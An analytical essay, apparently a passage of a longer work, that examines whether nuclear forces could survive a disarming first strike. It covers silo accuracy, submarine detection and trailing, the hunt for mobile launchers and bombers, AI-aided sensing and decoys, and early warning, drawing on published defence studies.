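The United States has the best-documented ability to destroy silos, but the number of targets is growing. Payne and Schneider (2025), in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options*, put its deployed strategic weapons at about 1,660 and doubt that these could fully threaten China's new missiles and underground facilities as well. They want the United States to put more warheads on its existing missiles, which they say would take months for the Trident and three to four years for the Minuteman. Lieber and Press warned in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) that if the United States insists on being able to destroy hundreds of hardened military sites even after absorbing an attack, it will need a large arsenal and will probably end up in a three-way arms race.

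Much less is known about Russian and Chinese accuracy. Lieber and Press say the necessary technology is within reach of both countries, but that does not show how well either has used it. The missiles that the Soviet Union deployed from 1988 were accurate enough for two warheads to have about a 90 percent chance of destroying an American silo. Russia therefore probably does not need modern American accuracy to destroy most American silos, if it is willing to use about 800 warheads on 400 of them. Outside estimates of the accuracy of current Russian and Chinese missiles deserve caution, given the mistakes of the early 1980s and the lack of public internal test records like those from the Soviet period.

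China has responded to its vulnerability partly by building more silos. In 2021, satellite images revealed about 300 new ones under construction in northern China. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are empty has to target them all. At two warheads per silo, that would take 600 warheads, and Russia's 136 silos would take another 272. The total of 872 is nearly as many warheads as American submarines carried in 2017, so almost none of those would be left for mobile launchers, submarine bases or command posts.

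## Can missile submarines be found at sea?

Missile submarines depend on staying hidden, because they cannot withstand a torpedo or a nearby nuclear explosion. During the Cold War the US Navy secretly followed many Soviet missile submarines, but nothing in the public record suggests that any country could now find all of a major rival's submarines once they had put to sea in a crisis.

### What one submarine can do

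Because silos now give so little protection, the claim that a first strike must fail depends mainly on submarines. Even a single surviving submarine can usually launch dozens of warheads.

| Country | Missile submarines | Warheads on one submarine | On patrol in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | about 90 | perhaps 8 to 10 |
| Russia | about 12 | up to 96 | no reliable public figure |
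| China | 6 | 12 or more | about 1 |
| Britain | 4 | about 40 | at least 1 |
| France | 4 | up to 96 | at least 1 |

These figures vary in reliability. The American load comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives around 1,000 warheads on 12 operational submarines, or about 83 each. The Russian and French figures assume 16 missiles with six warheads apiece, and real loads are probably lower. Britain once limited each submarine to 40 warheads, but it stopped publishing such numbers in 2021, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The Chinese figure assumes one warhead on each of 12 missiles. American officials have said privately that a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads. SIPRI estimates that China had at most 34 warheads deployed across all its forces in January 2026.

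The area a warhead destroys grows more slowly than its yield, so 90 warheads of 100 kilotons would do about as much damage to cities as 19 warheads of one megaton. Those 19 are roughly a tenth of the number in McNamara's criterion.

Even so, an attacker has little room for error. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. It will destroy all ten only about 35 percent of the time. On average, one submarine will escape with about 90 warheads, whereas a 96 percent effective attack on 200 single-warhead silos would leave eight.

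Submarines in port are much easier targets, because satellites can see them and they cannot move quickly. A surprise attack in peacetime could catch most of the Russian, Chinese, British and French fleets at their bases.

### Listening for a submarine

Light and radar hardly penetrate seawater, but sound can travel a long way, so navies mostly search by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener, but it usually gives only the direction of the sound, not its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It works against a silent target, but the target can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, and can turn away.

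The range of passive sonar depends heavily on how quiet the submarine is. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A submarine that emits a hundredth as much acoustic power is therefore audible at only a tenth of the distance, and each sensor covers only a hundredth of the area. Background noise also shortens the range. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that shipping has recently raised the noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, about tenfold per decade. By the same rule, a tenfold increase would cut detection ranges to about a third.

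A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American-type sensors could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, an exit from the East China Sea to the Pacific:

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Long array fixed to the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |

The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so even a good seabed array could miss a slow submarine. Nuclear submarines can be so quiet that they fail to detect each other. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

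More sensitive detection software also mistakes more noise for submarines. A large search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a target. If a system makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a target once in 100,000 times, it produces ten false alarms an hour. Each one takes time to investigate, and a tracking system can combine several into the path of a submarine that doesn't exist.

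### How quickly a contact goes stale

Finding a submarine once is not enough, because it keeps moving. If a submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction from a known position, it could be anywhere in a circle whose area grows with the square of the time elapsed. The last column gives the minimum number of nuclear warheads needed to cover the circle, assuming (generously for most warheads) that each destroys any submarine within 5 kilometres.

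| Time since last contact | Radius | Area to search | Warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 km | 79 sq km | 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 km | 314 sq km | 4 |
| 6 hours | 60 km | 11,300 sq km | 144 |
| 24 hours | 240 km | 181,000 sq km | 2,300 |
| 72 hours | 720 km | 1.6 million sq km | 20,700 |

An attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines, might hear everything within 10 kilometres while moving at 10 kilometres an hour, so it could search 200 square kilometres an hour. If a missile submarine moves at the same speed after the last contact, the circle that could contain it grows faster than that within 20 minutes. After a day, the circle grows by 15,000 square kilometres an hour, as much as 75 attack submarines could search in that time.

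Coastlines and ice limit where a submarine can be, and an experienced navy can guess where it is likely to go. But an ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, and the submarine keeps moving during that time. Even if the attacker knows its exact position at launch, one warhead is only just enough to destroy it. Following a submarine continuously therefore works much better for an attacker than searching for it when war seems near.

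### The Cold War trail

The US Navy could often find Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and 1970s because they were noisy and their missiles had short ranges. They had to cross the Atlantic or Pacific to get within range of the United States, and on the way they passed SOSUS, a network of listening arrays that the United States had been laying on the seabed since the 1950s. American attack submarines were quieter and could then follow the Soviet submarines without being heard.

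*U.S. Submarines Keep Vigilant Watch on Soviet Strategic Missile Submarines* describes how satellites could spot a submarine preparing for sea and how SOSUS arrays off northern Norway and between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could follow it out, which helped American submarines start trailing it. In March 1978 USS Batfish, towing an array of hydrophones more than 300 metres long, used such information to intercept a Yankee-class missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea. According to a Submarine Force Museum account, which draws on one of two heavily censored reports that the navy released about such operations, some Soviet submarines went undetected and American crews lost others they were following.

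Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, said of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were", in an interview with Ford and Rosenberg for *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (2005). He said an American attack submarine trailed each one at sea, and he believed the navy could have seriously damaged the force at very short notice in almost any circumstances.

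Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, use this record to challenge the belief that submarines and mobile missiles are easy to keep safe. They argue that the United States had important successes tracking both, during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. In a favourable review, Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, noted how often they use words such as "suggestive", "likely" and "could have" to describe intelligence capabilities. Long and Green also warn readers not to mistake their claims for stronger ones.

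The evidence shows that American submarines often trailed Soviet ones, and that Soviet submarines at sea were less safe than people outside the navy assumed. The evidence that the navy could have sunk them all before any fired is much weaker. Jeremiah's statement is the most direct, but he was recalling his own service's success, and the operational records that could confirm it remain largely secret. The Soviet Union also kept 80 to 90 percent of its roughly 65 missile submarines in port in the 1980s, so only about 7 to 13 were at sea on an ordinary day. If a crisis had sent dozens more out at once, the navy would have had far more submarines to follow.

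Even a Soviet submarine that was being trailed could have launched some of its missiles. The Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* describes some American plans to sink the submarine when the trailing crew heard its missile hatches open, or as it released its first missiles. That might have saved many cities, but it would only have limited the damage after the war had begun. A disarming strike would have required every trailing crew to attack at nearly the same moment, before the Soviet crews received orders to fire.

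### Quieter submarines and defended seas

In 1972 the Soviet Union sent the first Delta-class submarine to sea, with a missile that could fly 7,800 kilometres. Its successors could threaten the United States from the Barents Sea or the Sea of Okhotsk without passing the American hydrophone arrays. The Soviet navy could protect them there with ships, aircraft and attack submarines. Western analysts called these defended waters bastions.

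Soviet submarines also became quieter. CSBA's *Is America’s Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* dates the loss of the American advantage from the mid-1970s, after the spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, revealed to the Soviets how easily the Americans could hear their submarines. The Victor III, an attack submarine of the late 1970s, was quieter than the US Navy had expected. The Akula of the mid-1980s was nearly as quiet as American submarines, although Soviet missile submarines were still noisier than the Akula.

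The United States responded by planning to send its attack submarines into the bastions. Its Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, included attacks on missile submarines throughout a conventional war. Many civilian analysts doubted that this would work against quiet submarines in shallow water. Soviet commanders seem to have taken the threat seriously, since they committed much of their navy to protecting the bastions. Their behaviour is useful evidence, independent of American recollections, that they feared losing submarines over weeks of war, but it doesn't show that they expected to lose them all in an hour.

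The bastions are probably harder to enter today. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. A senior American general said in 2021 that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. US naval intelligence has judged that Russia's latest missile submarines, the Borei class, are only slightly louder than the cruise-missile submarines.

China's JL-2 missile, tested in July 2026 at a range of more than 7,200 kilometres, cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. To threaten it, a submarine carrying JL-2s would have to pass the sensors that the United States and Japan operate around the exits to the Pacific. But *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon believes China has replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. With the JL-3, Chinese submarines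 can stay closer to home, as the Soviet Deltas did.

Assessments conflict on how noisy China's missile submarines are. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that the Type 094 was easier to detect than the Soviet Akula. An earlier Chinese source had claimed that it was as quiet as an American Los Angeles-class attack submarine, which would make it about as quiet as the Akula. China has since modified the design. Two American specialists wrote in 2023 that China was about to produce world-class nuclear submarines, which implies that it had not yet done so. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer who wanted the navy to follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol, told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough to find with high certainty once a crisis had begun. No public measurements settle the question. The claim that Chinese submarines are noisy enough for the United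 States to find them all easily is probably out of date, but a well-placed attack submarine may still be able to trail one.

### How long a search would take

Stefanick worked through a hypothetical search that favours the hunter. Five missile submarines are at sea in 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of either the Russian or the Chinese bastions. Each stays in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the United States knows the boundaries. Two attack submarines search each area unopposed at 10 kilometres an hour, detecting everything within 10 kilometres without false alarms.

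If the five missile submarines stayed still, a complete search would take 63 days. But they move and may enter water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding them rises more and more slowly. The chance of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days.

A disarming strike needs a much faster search. For a 95 percent chance of finding all five submarines within three days, the United States would have to search about 95 times as fast. That would take about 950 attack submarines instead of ten, or sensors that could hear a submarine from about 950 kilometres away. The United States would also have to track the first submarine it found until it had found the last.

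The defenders can also search for the hunters. Russia and China are installing seabed sensors in their bastions, and can use aircraft and loud active sonar there with little risk. According to Stefanick, the outcome then depends on who finds whom first. If the defenders are twice as likely to find a hunter as that hunter is to find its target, the hunter finds its target first one time in three. Five hunters, each seeking a different submarine at those odds, would all succeed about once in 243 attempts.

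The United States could avoid most of this by trailing its rivals' submarines from when they leave port in peacetime. Assigning ten attack submarines to each of two rivals would use 20 of the American fleet of about 50, some of which are always under repair. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would also need attack submarines to sink Chinese warships and protect its aircraft carriers.

### Claims of a transparent ocean

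Some analysts expect new technology to overturn these calculations. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that machine learning might help locate submarines by sifting large amounts of data, but cautioned that a disarming strike needs the answers in real time. The essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (pimpale, July 2026) goes further, arguing that AI could speed up military research and cut production costs so much that a country could build the necessary sensors in large numbers. In a surprise peacetime attack, that country would then have to find only "a handful" of submarines at sea, and missile defences would intercept whatever they launched.

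Underwater drones could add many more searchers, but they have trouble following a nuclear submarine. A Chinese study estimated that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen power system could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, which takes about 30 hours, or 2,780 kilometres at about half that speed, which takes about 12 days. A missile submarine can stay at sea for months. To follow one for that long, drones would have to take over from one another at places they could not know in advance. Stefanick calculates that if drones can signal one another over only 10 kilometres, this would require about 100,000 of them spread over 10 million square kilometres, and many more in transit or under repair.

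That number depends heavily on the signalling distance. With a range of 50 kilometres, the same grid would need only 4,000 drones, which a rich country might be able to afford if AI made them much cheaper. However, a signal that carries 50 kilometres is easier for the submarine to hear. Cheap drones would therefore help most where the hunter doesn't need to hide, usually in its own waters.

Satellites avoid the problem of endurance. A laser might pick out a submarine in the upper layers of the ocean, but its light cannot get through cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between 50 and 80 percent of the time. Stefanick estimates that a laser in low orbit would need about 2 kilowatts to fire three pulses at a submarine as it passed over, and that covers only one line across the sea. Submarines are about 170 metres long, so searching a strip 100 kilometres wide would take nearly 600 such lines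 and more than a megawatt of laser power. Radar works through cloud and can sometimes detect the faint disturbance a submarine's wake makes at the surface. But the signal is much weaker when the wind is strong or the submarine is slow and deep, as missile submarines on patrol normally are.

Magnetic sensors are a more serious possibility. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and existing instruments can detect this from about a kilometre away. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could extend the range to 6 kilometres. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, these sensors would have to detect a signal about 1/216 as strong and distinguish it from natural variations in the field and any magnetic decoys.

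If they could, an aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour would search 6,000 square kilometres an hour, 30 times as much as the attack submarine in Stefanick's example. A hundred such aircraft kept in the air could cover 30 million square kilometres, a plausible size for the American patrol areas, in about two days. They would need about 11 days for a 95 percent chance of finding all of ten moving submarines. Such a sensor would be more worrying than the drones or lasers. But a hundred aircraft crossing the Atlantic and Pacific day and night would be obvious, and over a Russian or Chinese bastion they would have to survive air defences.

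Better computer analysis could improve every one of these sensors. Stefanick found that neural networks helped to classify sounds but still did worse when the signal was faint compared with the noise. He completed his survey by early 2024, so it is weak evidence about what the AI systems of 2026 can do. More fundamentally, he argues that no program can recover information that the sensor never recorded. His forecast is uncertain mainly because navies keep secret how much usable information they still fail to extract from their recordings.

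The same advances help submarines hide. A decoy can play a recording of a real submarine, and Russian designers have advertised a drone called Surrogat that imitates one over a range of 1,400 kilometres. New sensors are easier to power, repair and connect in a country's own waters than in a distant ocean, so Stefanick expects the sensors to protect missile submarines before they threaten them. He considers American submarines at sea "essentially invulnerable" now and probably for at least the next 20 years. pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI could adapt faster than its rival. That may be true of software, but the country would still have to build the sensors, test them against quiet submarines and install them across an ocean, and a rival that noticed could send more submarines to sea.

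The American fleet is the least vulnerable, with several submarines spread over tens of millions of square kilometres. China, Britain and France may each have only one at sea on an ordinary day, and an attacker that followed it from port would not have to search for it. A second submarine on patrol would help a great deal, because an attacker with a 20 percent chance of tracking any given submarine would have only a 4 percent chance of tracking both.

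## Can mobile launchers and bombers be caught before they act?

A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries, raises and fires a missile. Satellites and aircraft can detect it because it lacks the cover that seawater gives a submarine. Analysts usually assume that a blast pressure of 5 to 10 psi would wreck it, while a silo may withstand thousands of psi.

A launcher in its garrison is an easy target because its location is known. Glaser and Fetter reported in 2016 that China kept its launchers in garrison except for training, and stored the warheads separately. In a crisis, specialised trains and trucks would have to bring the two together, so an attacker that noticed the movement could hit the storage sites, or the tunnels and bridges on the way. Glaser and Fetter describe Russia as routinely keeping some launchers in the field in peacetime, but pimpale thinks it does not.

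Once a mobile launcher has left its base, the attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, and land a warhead close enough to destroy it before it drives away.

### From sighting to impact

If a launcher can drive in any direction, the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen, as with a submarine.

In *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (2017), an exchange of letters by Green, Long and colleagues, Glaser and Fetter imagine a launcher that can cross the Gobi Desert at 65 kilometres an hour. American ballistic missiles carried about 1,490 warheads under the arms treaty then in force. Together, these warheads could destroy launchers over 25,000 to 60,000 square kilometres, an average of 17 to 40 square kilometres per warhead, which gives the last column below.

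| Time from last sighting to impact | Farthest the launcher could be | Area to cover | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 92 sq km | 2–6 |
| 10 minutes | 11 km | 370 sq km | 9–22 |
| 20 minutes | 22 km | 1,500 sq km | 37–88 |
| 30 minutes | 33 km | 3,300 sq km | 80–200 |
| 60 minutes | 65 km | 13,300 sq km | 330–790 |

Glaser and Fetter conclude that, with a flight time of 30 minutes, the entire American missile force could destroy only 8 to 20 such launchers, even if the United States knew where each one was at the moment of firing and could aim instantly. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* cites a 1988 analysis in which retargeting ten Minuteman missiles took just under 12 minutes, even with improved procedures. Adding 12 minutes to the flight time nearly doubles the area a launcher could have reached, to 6,500 square kilometres.

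A launcher that has to stay on a road is much easier to hit, because the stretch of road it could have reached grows only in proportion to the delay. In their 2016 article, Glaser and Fetter thought China's DF-31A launcher almost certainly could not leave paved roads. They estimated that a few to a dozen warheads would probably destroy one seen driving down a highway. China then had about 25 of them, so an attacker that could track them all would have needed 100 to 300 warheads if they were moving and as few as 25 if they were parked. The desert launcher is a vehicle they think China could build, so their example is better evidence of how China could protect its launchers than of how safe they were at the time.

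The attacker can also shorten the delay by firing from submarines near the coast, whose missiles pimpale says could reach some inland targets in under ten minutes. By the same arithmetic, destroying a launcher in open desert would then take 9 to 22 warheads, and destroying one on a road would take two or three.

Sending the warhead new directions in flight would help even more, but it would rely on the kind of outside signal that the United States keeps out of its nuclear weapons. Press recalls a nuclear weapons expert who wished America's enemies would let their missiles receive such updates, because American hackers would break into the system within a minute.

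### Listening for Soviet launchers

The Soviet Union deployed a road-mobile ICBM, the SS-25, in 1985, and a rail-mobile one, the SS-24, soon afterwards. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Case for Mobile ICBMs*, written in the late 1980s, judged it highly likely that the Soviets were responding to the growing threat to their silos. In July 1985, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to make it possible to attack these missiles. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Even at 75 percent, a quarter of the launchers would have survived, so the programme would have limited the damage from Soviet retaliation without preventing it.

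*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* explains how the search probably worked. A launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, and the convoy was likely to communicate by radio. Several satellites picking up the same signal could trace it to an area several kilometres across. If analysts also learned to read the messages, they could gradually match the code names for launch sites to real locations. The United States began developing a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

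The public evidence supports Long and Green's claim that these methods had some success, but little more. Censors removed the two pages of the NSA history that deal with mobile missiles. A Russian officer wrote that the Americans had located the rail-mobile missiles from their radio traffic, but he was relying on Western press reports. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid also says that the NSA intercepted their communications, but that does not show that the United States could have destroyed all the missiles at once.

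### The Scud hunt of 1991

The best-known wartime search for mobile launchers took place in the Gulf War. For six weeks, an American-led coalition with complete control of the air hunted Iraq's roughly 30 launchers for Scuds, short-range missiles that carried conventional warheads.

Glaser and Fetter put the number of flights in search of Scud missiles at roughly 1,000, while James Acton, a physicist who writes on nuclear policy, puts it at about 1,500. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* lists 2,493 flights against Scud targets, but that figure may include attacks on factories and storage sites as well as mobile launchers.

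Aircrews in the Gulf War reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers, over three times as many as Iraq had. An Air Force survey cited on GulfLINK, the US Defense Department's website on the war, confirmed no kills and found that most and possibly all of the targets were decoys, other vehicles or other objects that looked like Scuds. Commandos on the ground may have done better. The magazine reports that they found nine launchers under a bridge and helped destroy a site where Iraq was preparing a barrage of up to 29 missiles.

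Launches did fall during the hunt. According to an Air Force text reproduced in GulfLINK (1996), Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and one a day in the remaining 33. The Air Force credited the hunt, which is plausible because crews that fear aircraft spend more time hiding. But on the fortieth day a Scud hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people. Cutting launches by four-fifths was worthwhile in a conventional air campaign, but even one missile a day from a nuclear power would have been a catastrophe. The Pentagon's report on the war, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, called finding and destroying mobile missiles "difficult and costly".

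The Scud hunt may nevertheless make launchers look safer than they are. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* gives five reasons:

- Nobody had mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war, whereas American intelligence studied the Soviet launchers for years.
- Iraq sent orders by landline and courier, which would be a slow and fragile way to control nuclear weapons.
- The coalition used conventional bombs, which have to land much closer than a nuclear warhead.
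- A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25 and is easier to hide.
- Scuds did not threaten American cities, so pilots had less reason to take risks.

Glaser and Fetter accept several of these points. They add that American crews often located a launcher, but not precisely enough to hit it with an ordinary bomb, a problem that a nuclear warhead would largely solve. But China is vastly larger than Iraq and has much better air defences. The comparison is too loose to provide a success rate for a nuclear attack, but the false kills suggest that an attacker could wrongly believe it had destroyed every launcher.

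### Iranian launchers and Russian bombers

Israel had more success against Iran in June 2025. On the fourth day of the war, the Israeli military said it had destroyed more than 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's total. By Israeli counts, Iran still fired around 550 ballistic missiles during the 12-day war. The launcher figure comes from Israel, and similar claims by attackers proved badly wrong in 1991. Even if the figure is right, about 240 launchers remained after three days, and each could have fired in that time.

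*Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* (Neamatian Monemi, Gelareh and Maculan, 2026) reports that a second war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and led to a negotiated ceasefire. For a disarming strike, the number of launchers destroyed before they fire anything matters more than the total destroyed by the end of such a war.

An air force fighting for days can use the enemy's launches to help find the launchers. In 1991, American satellites detected the heat of each Scud as it rose, which gave aircraft an area to search. Crews that missed a launcher could try again the next day. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find the launchers before any of them fired, since a single launch would mean that the strike had failed.

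Once airborne, bombers are very hard to hit with ballistic missiles. A bomber that has flown at 800 kilometres an hour for five minutes could be anywhere in 14,000 square kilometres, more than four times the area the desert launcher could reach in half an hour. Bombers therefore survive only if they are ready to take off in time. In 1960 Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, called Soviet bombers "just sitting ducks", noting that they took six to eight hours just to load.

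Ukraine showed on 1 June 2025 that bombers can still be caught on the ground. Its security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near several air bases, including one in Siberia. The service said it had hit 41 aircraft, including 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. If the 41 aircraft were roughly 34 percent of the fleet, Russia had about 120, and by the American estimate it lost about one in twelve.

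This attack resembled a first strike more closely than the campaigns against Iran did, because it came without warning and took place in a single day. It took more than 18 months to prepare. The attack is good evidence that bombers parked in the open are vulnerable even to cheap weapons, but it provides little evidence about bombers on alert. Russia still had most of its bombers and all of its nuclear missiles afterward.

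### The case that sensors are winning

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that better sensors are doing to hidden weapons what accuracy has done to silos. They identify five trends:

1. Drones, ground sensors and computer spying now supplement satellites, submarines and piloted aircraft.
2. These sensors collect more kinds of signal, including vapours that leak from distant facilities.
3. Many can watch a place continuously, where early spy planes and satellites took occasional snapshots.
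4. They can pick out smaller objects. The first American spy satellites could see things about 25 feet across, and current ones reportedly can see things smaller than four inches.
5. The results arrive almost at once, when film from early satellites could take weeks to reach an analyst.

They tested the argument on a hypothetical American attack on North Korea's mobile missiles. The first part of the search used satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a detailed image from many radar echoes as the satellite moves. It works at night and through cloud, and newer processing can also pick out moving vehicles. Even a civilian satellite can scan a strip 150 kilometres wide well enough to detect a truck. If the United States and its allies pooled their satellites, one might pass within view as often as every 24 minutes. (Lieber and Press count 20 military satellites, each making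 about 2.5 useful passes a day, which would average one every 29 minutes. The shorter gap needs about three passes each.)

A launcher could use the gap to move from one shelter to another. At 40 kilometres an hour it would cover 16 kilometres in 24 minutes, so the crew would need a shelter within that distance and an accurate timetable of the satellites. Lieber and Press therefore added drones:

| Drones in the model | Share of North Korean roads they could observe |
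|---|---|
| Four circling 80 km outside the country | 54% |
| Four stealthy ones inside it, each able to reach a suspect vehicle's area within five minutes | 84% |
| Both groups | 97% |

These figures measure how much road the drones could see, which is only an upper limit on the chance of destroying a launcher. The inner group also relies on other sensors to direct it. Even if the attacker had a 97 percent chance of destroying each launcher, it would destroy a whole force of ten about 74 percent of the time, but a whole force of 100 only about 5 percent of the time.

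The size difference that Ludvik pointed out is a bigger obstacle. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and drones outside its borders could see little of the interior. An attacker that knew where the launchers usually went could ignore most of the country, which is why Lieber and Press emphasise years of peacetime mapping so heavily. They concede that a state with strong air defences and anti-satellite weapons could keep its launchers safe, and that countries with considerable resources can resist the trend at high cost.

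They still expect the hunters to gain overall. Hunters are usually richer than the countries they are hunting, and the hidden force has to defeat every kind of sensor at once. Some countermeasures also create new weaknesses. A launcher that avoids coastal roads escapes the drones offshore but has fewer places to go, and one that keeps radio silence may miss the order to fire. The argument is strong for North Korea but less convincing for Russia and China, which can afford to counter several kinds of sensor.

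### The dispute over China

Glaser and Fetter disagree with their critics, Brendan Green and Austin Long, about whether China could keep its mobile launchers from being found. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter estimated that enough radar satellites to watch the launchers would cost at least $100 billion, and noted that Congress had rejected a similar idea as too expensive in 2005. They thought China could defeat the satellites anyway by using decoys, hiding launchers in tunnels or behind mountains, coating them to weaken the radar echo, and jamming or destroying the satellites.

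Green and colleagues include Green and Long's reply that this analysis stops too early. They call the mistake the "fallacy of the last move", meaning that it treats one side's countermeasure as the end of the contest. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) makes a similar point by describing the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. The main exchanges went as follows:

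| Chinese measure | Green and Long's answer | Glaser and Fetter's response |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Sensors that record many wavelengths could tell them from real launchers | Cover the real launchers so that they look like decoys |
| Jamming the radar | The United States could attack the jammers, which also show where to look | Deploy hundreds of cheap jammers for each missile |
| Radio silence | Crews must coordinate fuel, rest and movement, so silence will break down over time | In the 2016 article: very short transmissions and more use of landlines |
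| Firing from unprepared sites | Satellite navigation may fail in wartime, which would tie launchers to known sites | Survey thousands of sites in advance or use ground-based navigation |

Green and Long also objected that steep mountain roads would restrict such heavy vehicles, and that the United States could find and attack tunnel entrances. They suggested hiding sensors beside the roads. Glaser and Fetter answered that roadside sensors would fail if the launchers left the roads, and that noise could fool the sensors. In the Vietnam War, the Viet Cong played recordings of trucks to fool American listening devices.

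Glaser and Fetter are more persuasive about jammers, because a decoy or jammer can be far cheaper than the warheads an attacker would use on it. A hundred missiles with several hundred jammers each would present tens of thousands of possible targets. On endurance, Green and Long make the stronger case. Launchers that have been on the road for weeks need fuel and repairs, their crews need rest, and someone could notice them at each stop. This matters more the longer a crisis lasts before an attack.

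The argument that tracking mobile launchers from space would cost too much has weakened more than the others. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter thought the price of space radar was unlikely to fall much. A year later they wrote that miniature radars might allow nearly continuous coverage in all weather, at a much lower cost than ten years earlier. Companies have since put dozens of small radar satellites into orbit. The case that launchers would survive now has to rest mainly on deception, dispersal and the time it takes a warhead to arrive.

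### AI for searching and for hiding

Cheaper satellites produce more images than people can examine, and AI could help the attacker most by analyzing them. Press argues that machine learning suits this task because it detects faint patterns in large amounts of noise, and that it will improve with more examples of launchers. In pimpale's scenario of cheap, AI-designed sensors, satellites and automated image analysis could find most launchers even after they had dispersed, although the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

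Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that carefully designed false data could make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence. An enemy might also corrupt the data used to train the network. Press cites Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) for the wider debate over whether AI can aid deception as effectively as detection. A defender could use AI to design decoys, test them against image-recognition programs, and plan movements that mislead the attacker about where the real launchers are.

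Better recognition software can reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs, and decoys can raise it again. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 launchers are hidden among a million other large vehicles and a program recognises 99 of them. If it also mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher, it produces 1,000 false targets. A better program that makes this mistake once in 100,000 produces only ten. At four warheads per target, the attacker then needs about 440 warheads instead of about 4,400, and the United States could supply 440. If the defender adds 1,000 decoys and the program mistakes half of them for launchers, the attacker needs more than 2,400. In all three cases, the program still misses one real launcher.

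The attacker would have trouble knowing which of these situations it was in. It can test its program on old images and on its own vehicles, but it cannot be sure the defender has shown all its decoys in peacetime. The defender, in turn, does not know what the attacker's program can recognise. Press says even sceptics about AI expect it to make governments less confident that their own forces are safe. A government that doubts its launchers can stay hidden may send them out earlier in a crisis, or plan to fire them sooner.

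## Does early warning rescue forces that could not survive an attack?

Early warning can make silo missiles a deterrent even if they could not survive an attack, because the attacker cannot count on destroying them before they are launched. But this requires a leader to decide within minutes whether an attack is real. Warning also gives no protection against weapons that the sensors miss.

### How satellites and radars detect an attack

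A long-range missile is easiest to see in its first few minutes, while its engines are burning. Satellites detect the infrared glow of the exhaust against the cold Earth, as Gorgoń (2026) explains in *Launch on warning*. The American satellite programme MIDAS first did this in May 1963, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Once the engines stop, the satellites lose most of the signal, and ground radars have to find the warheads later in their flight.

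Those radars cannot detect warheads below the horizon. A warhead 1,000 kilometres up comes into view about 3,700 kilometres away, and at six kilometres a second it covers that distance in about ten minutes. Placing a radar well in front of the silos adds a few more minutes of warning.

Russia had lost all its old warning satellites by February 2015, according to posts listed in Podvig's *Blog archive*, and had launched only one replacement by March 2017. Kristensen and colleagues therefore estimated that month that the United States would have about 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack and Russia 15 or less.

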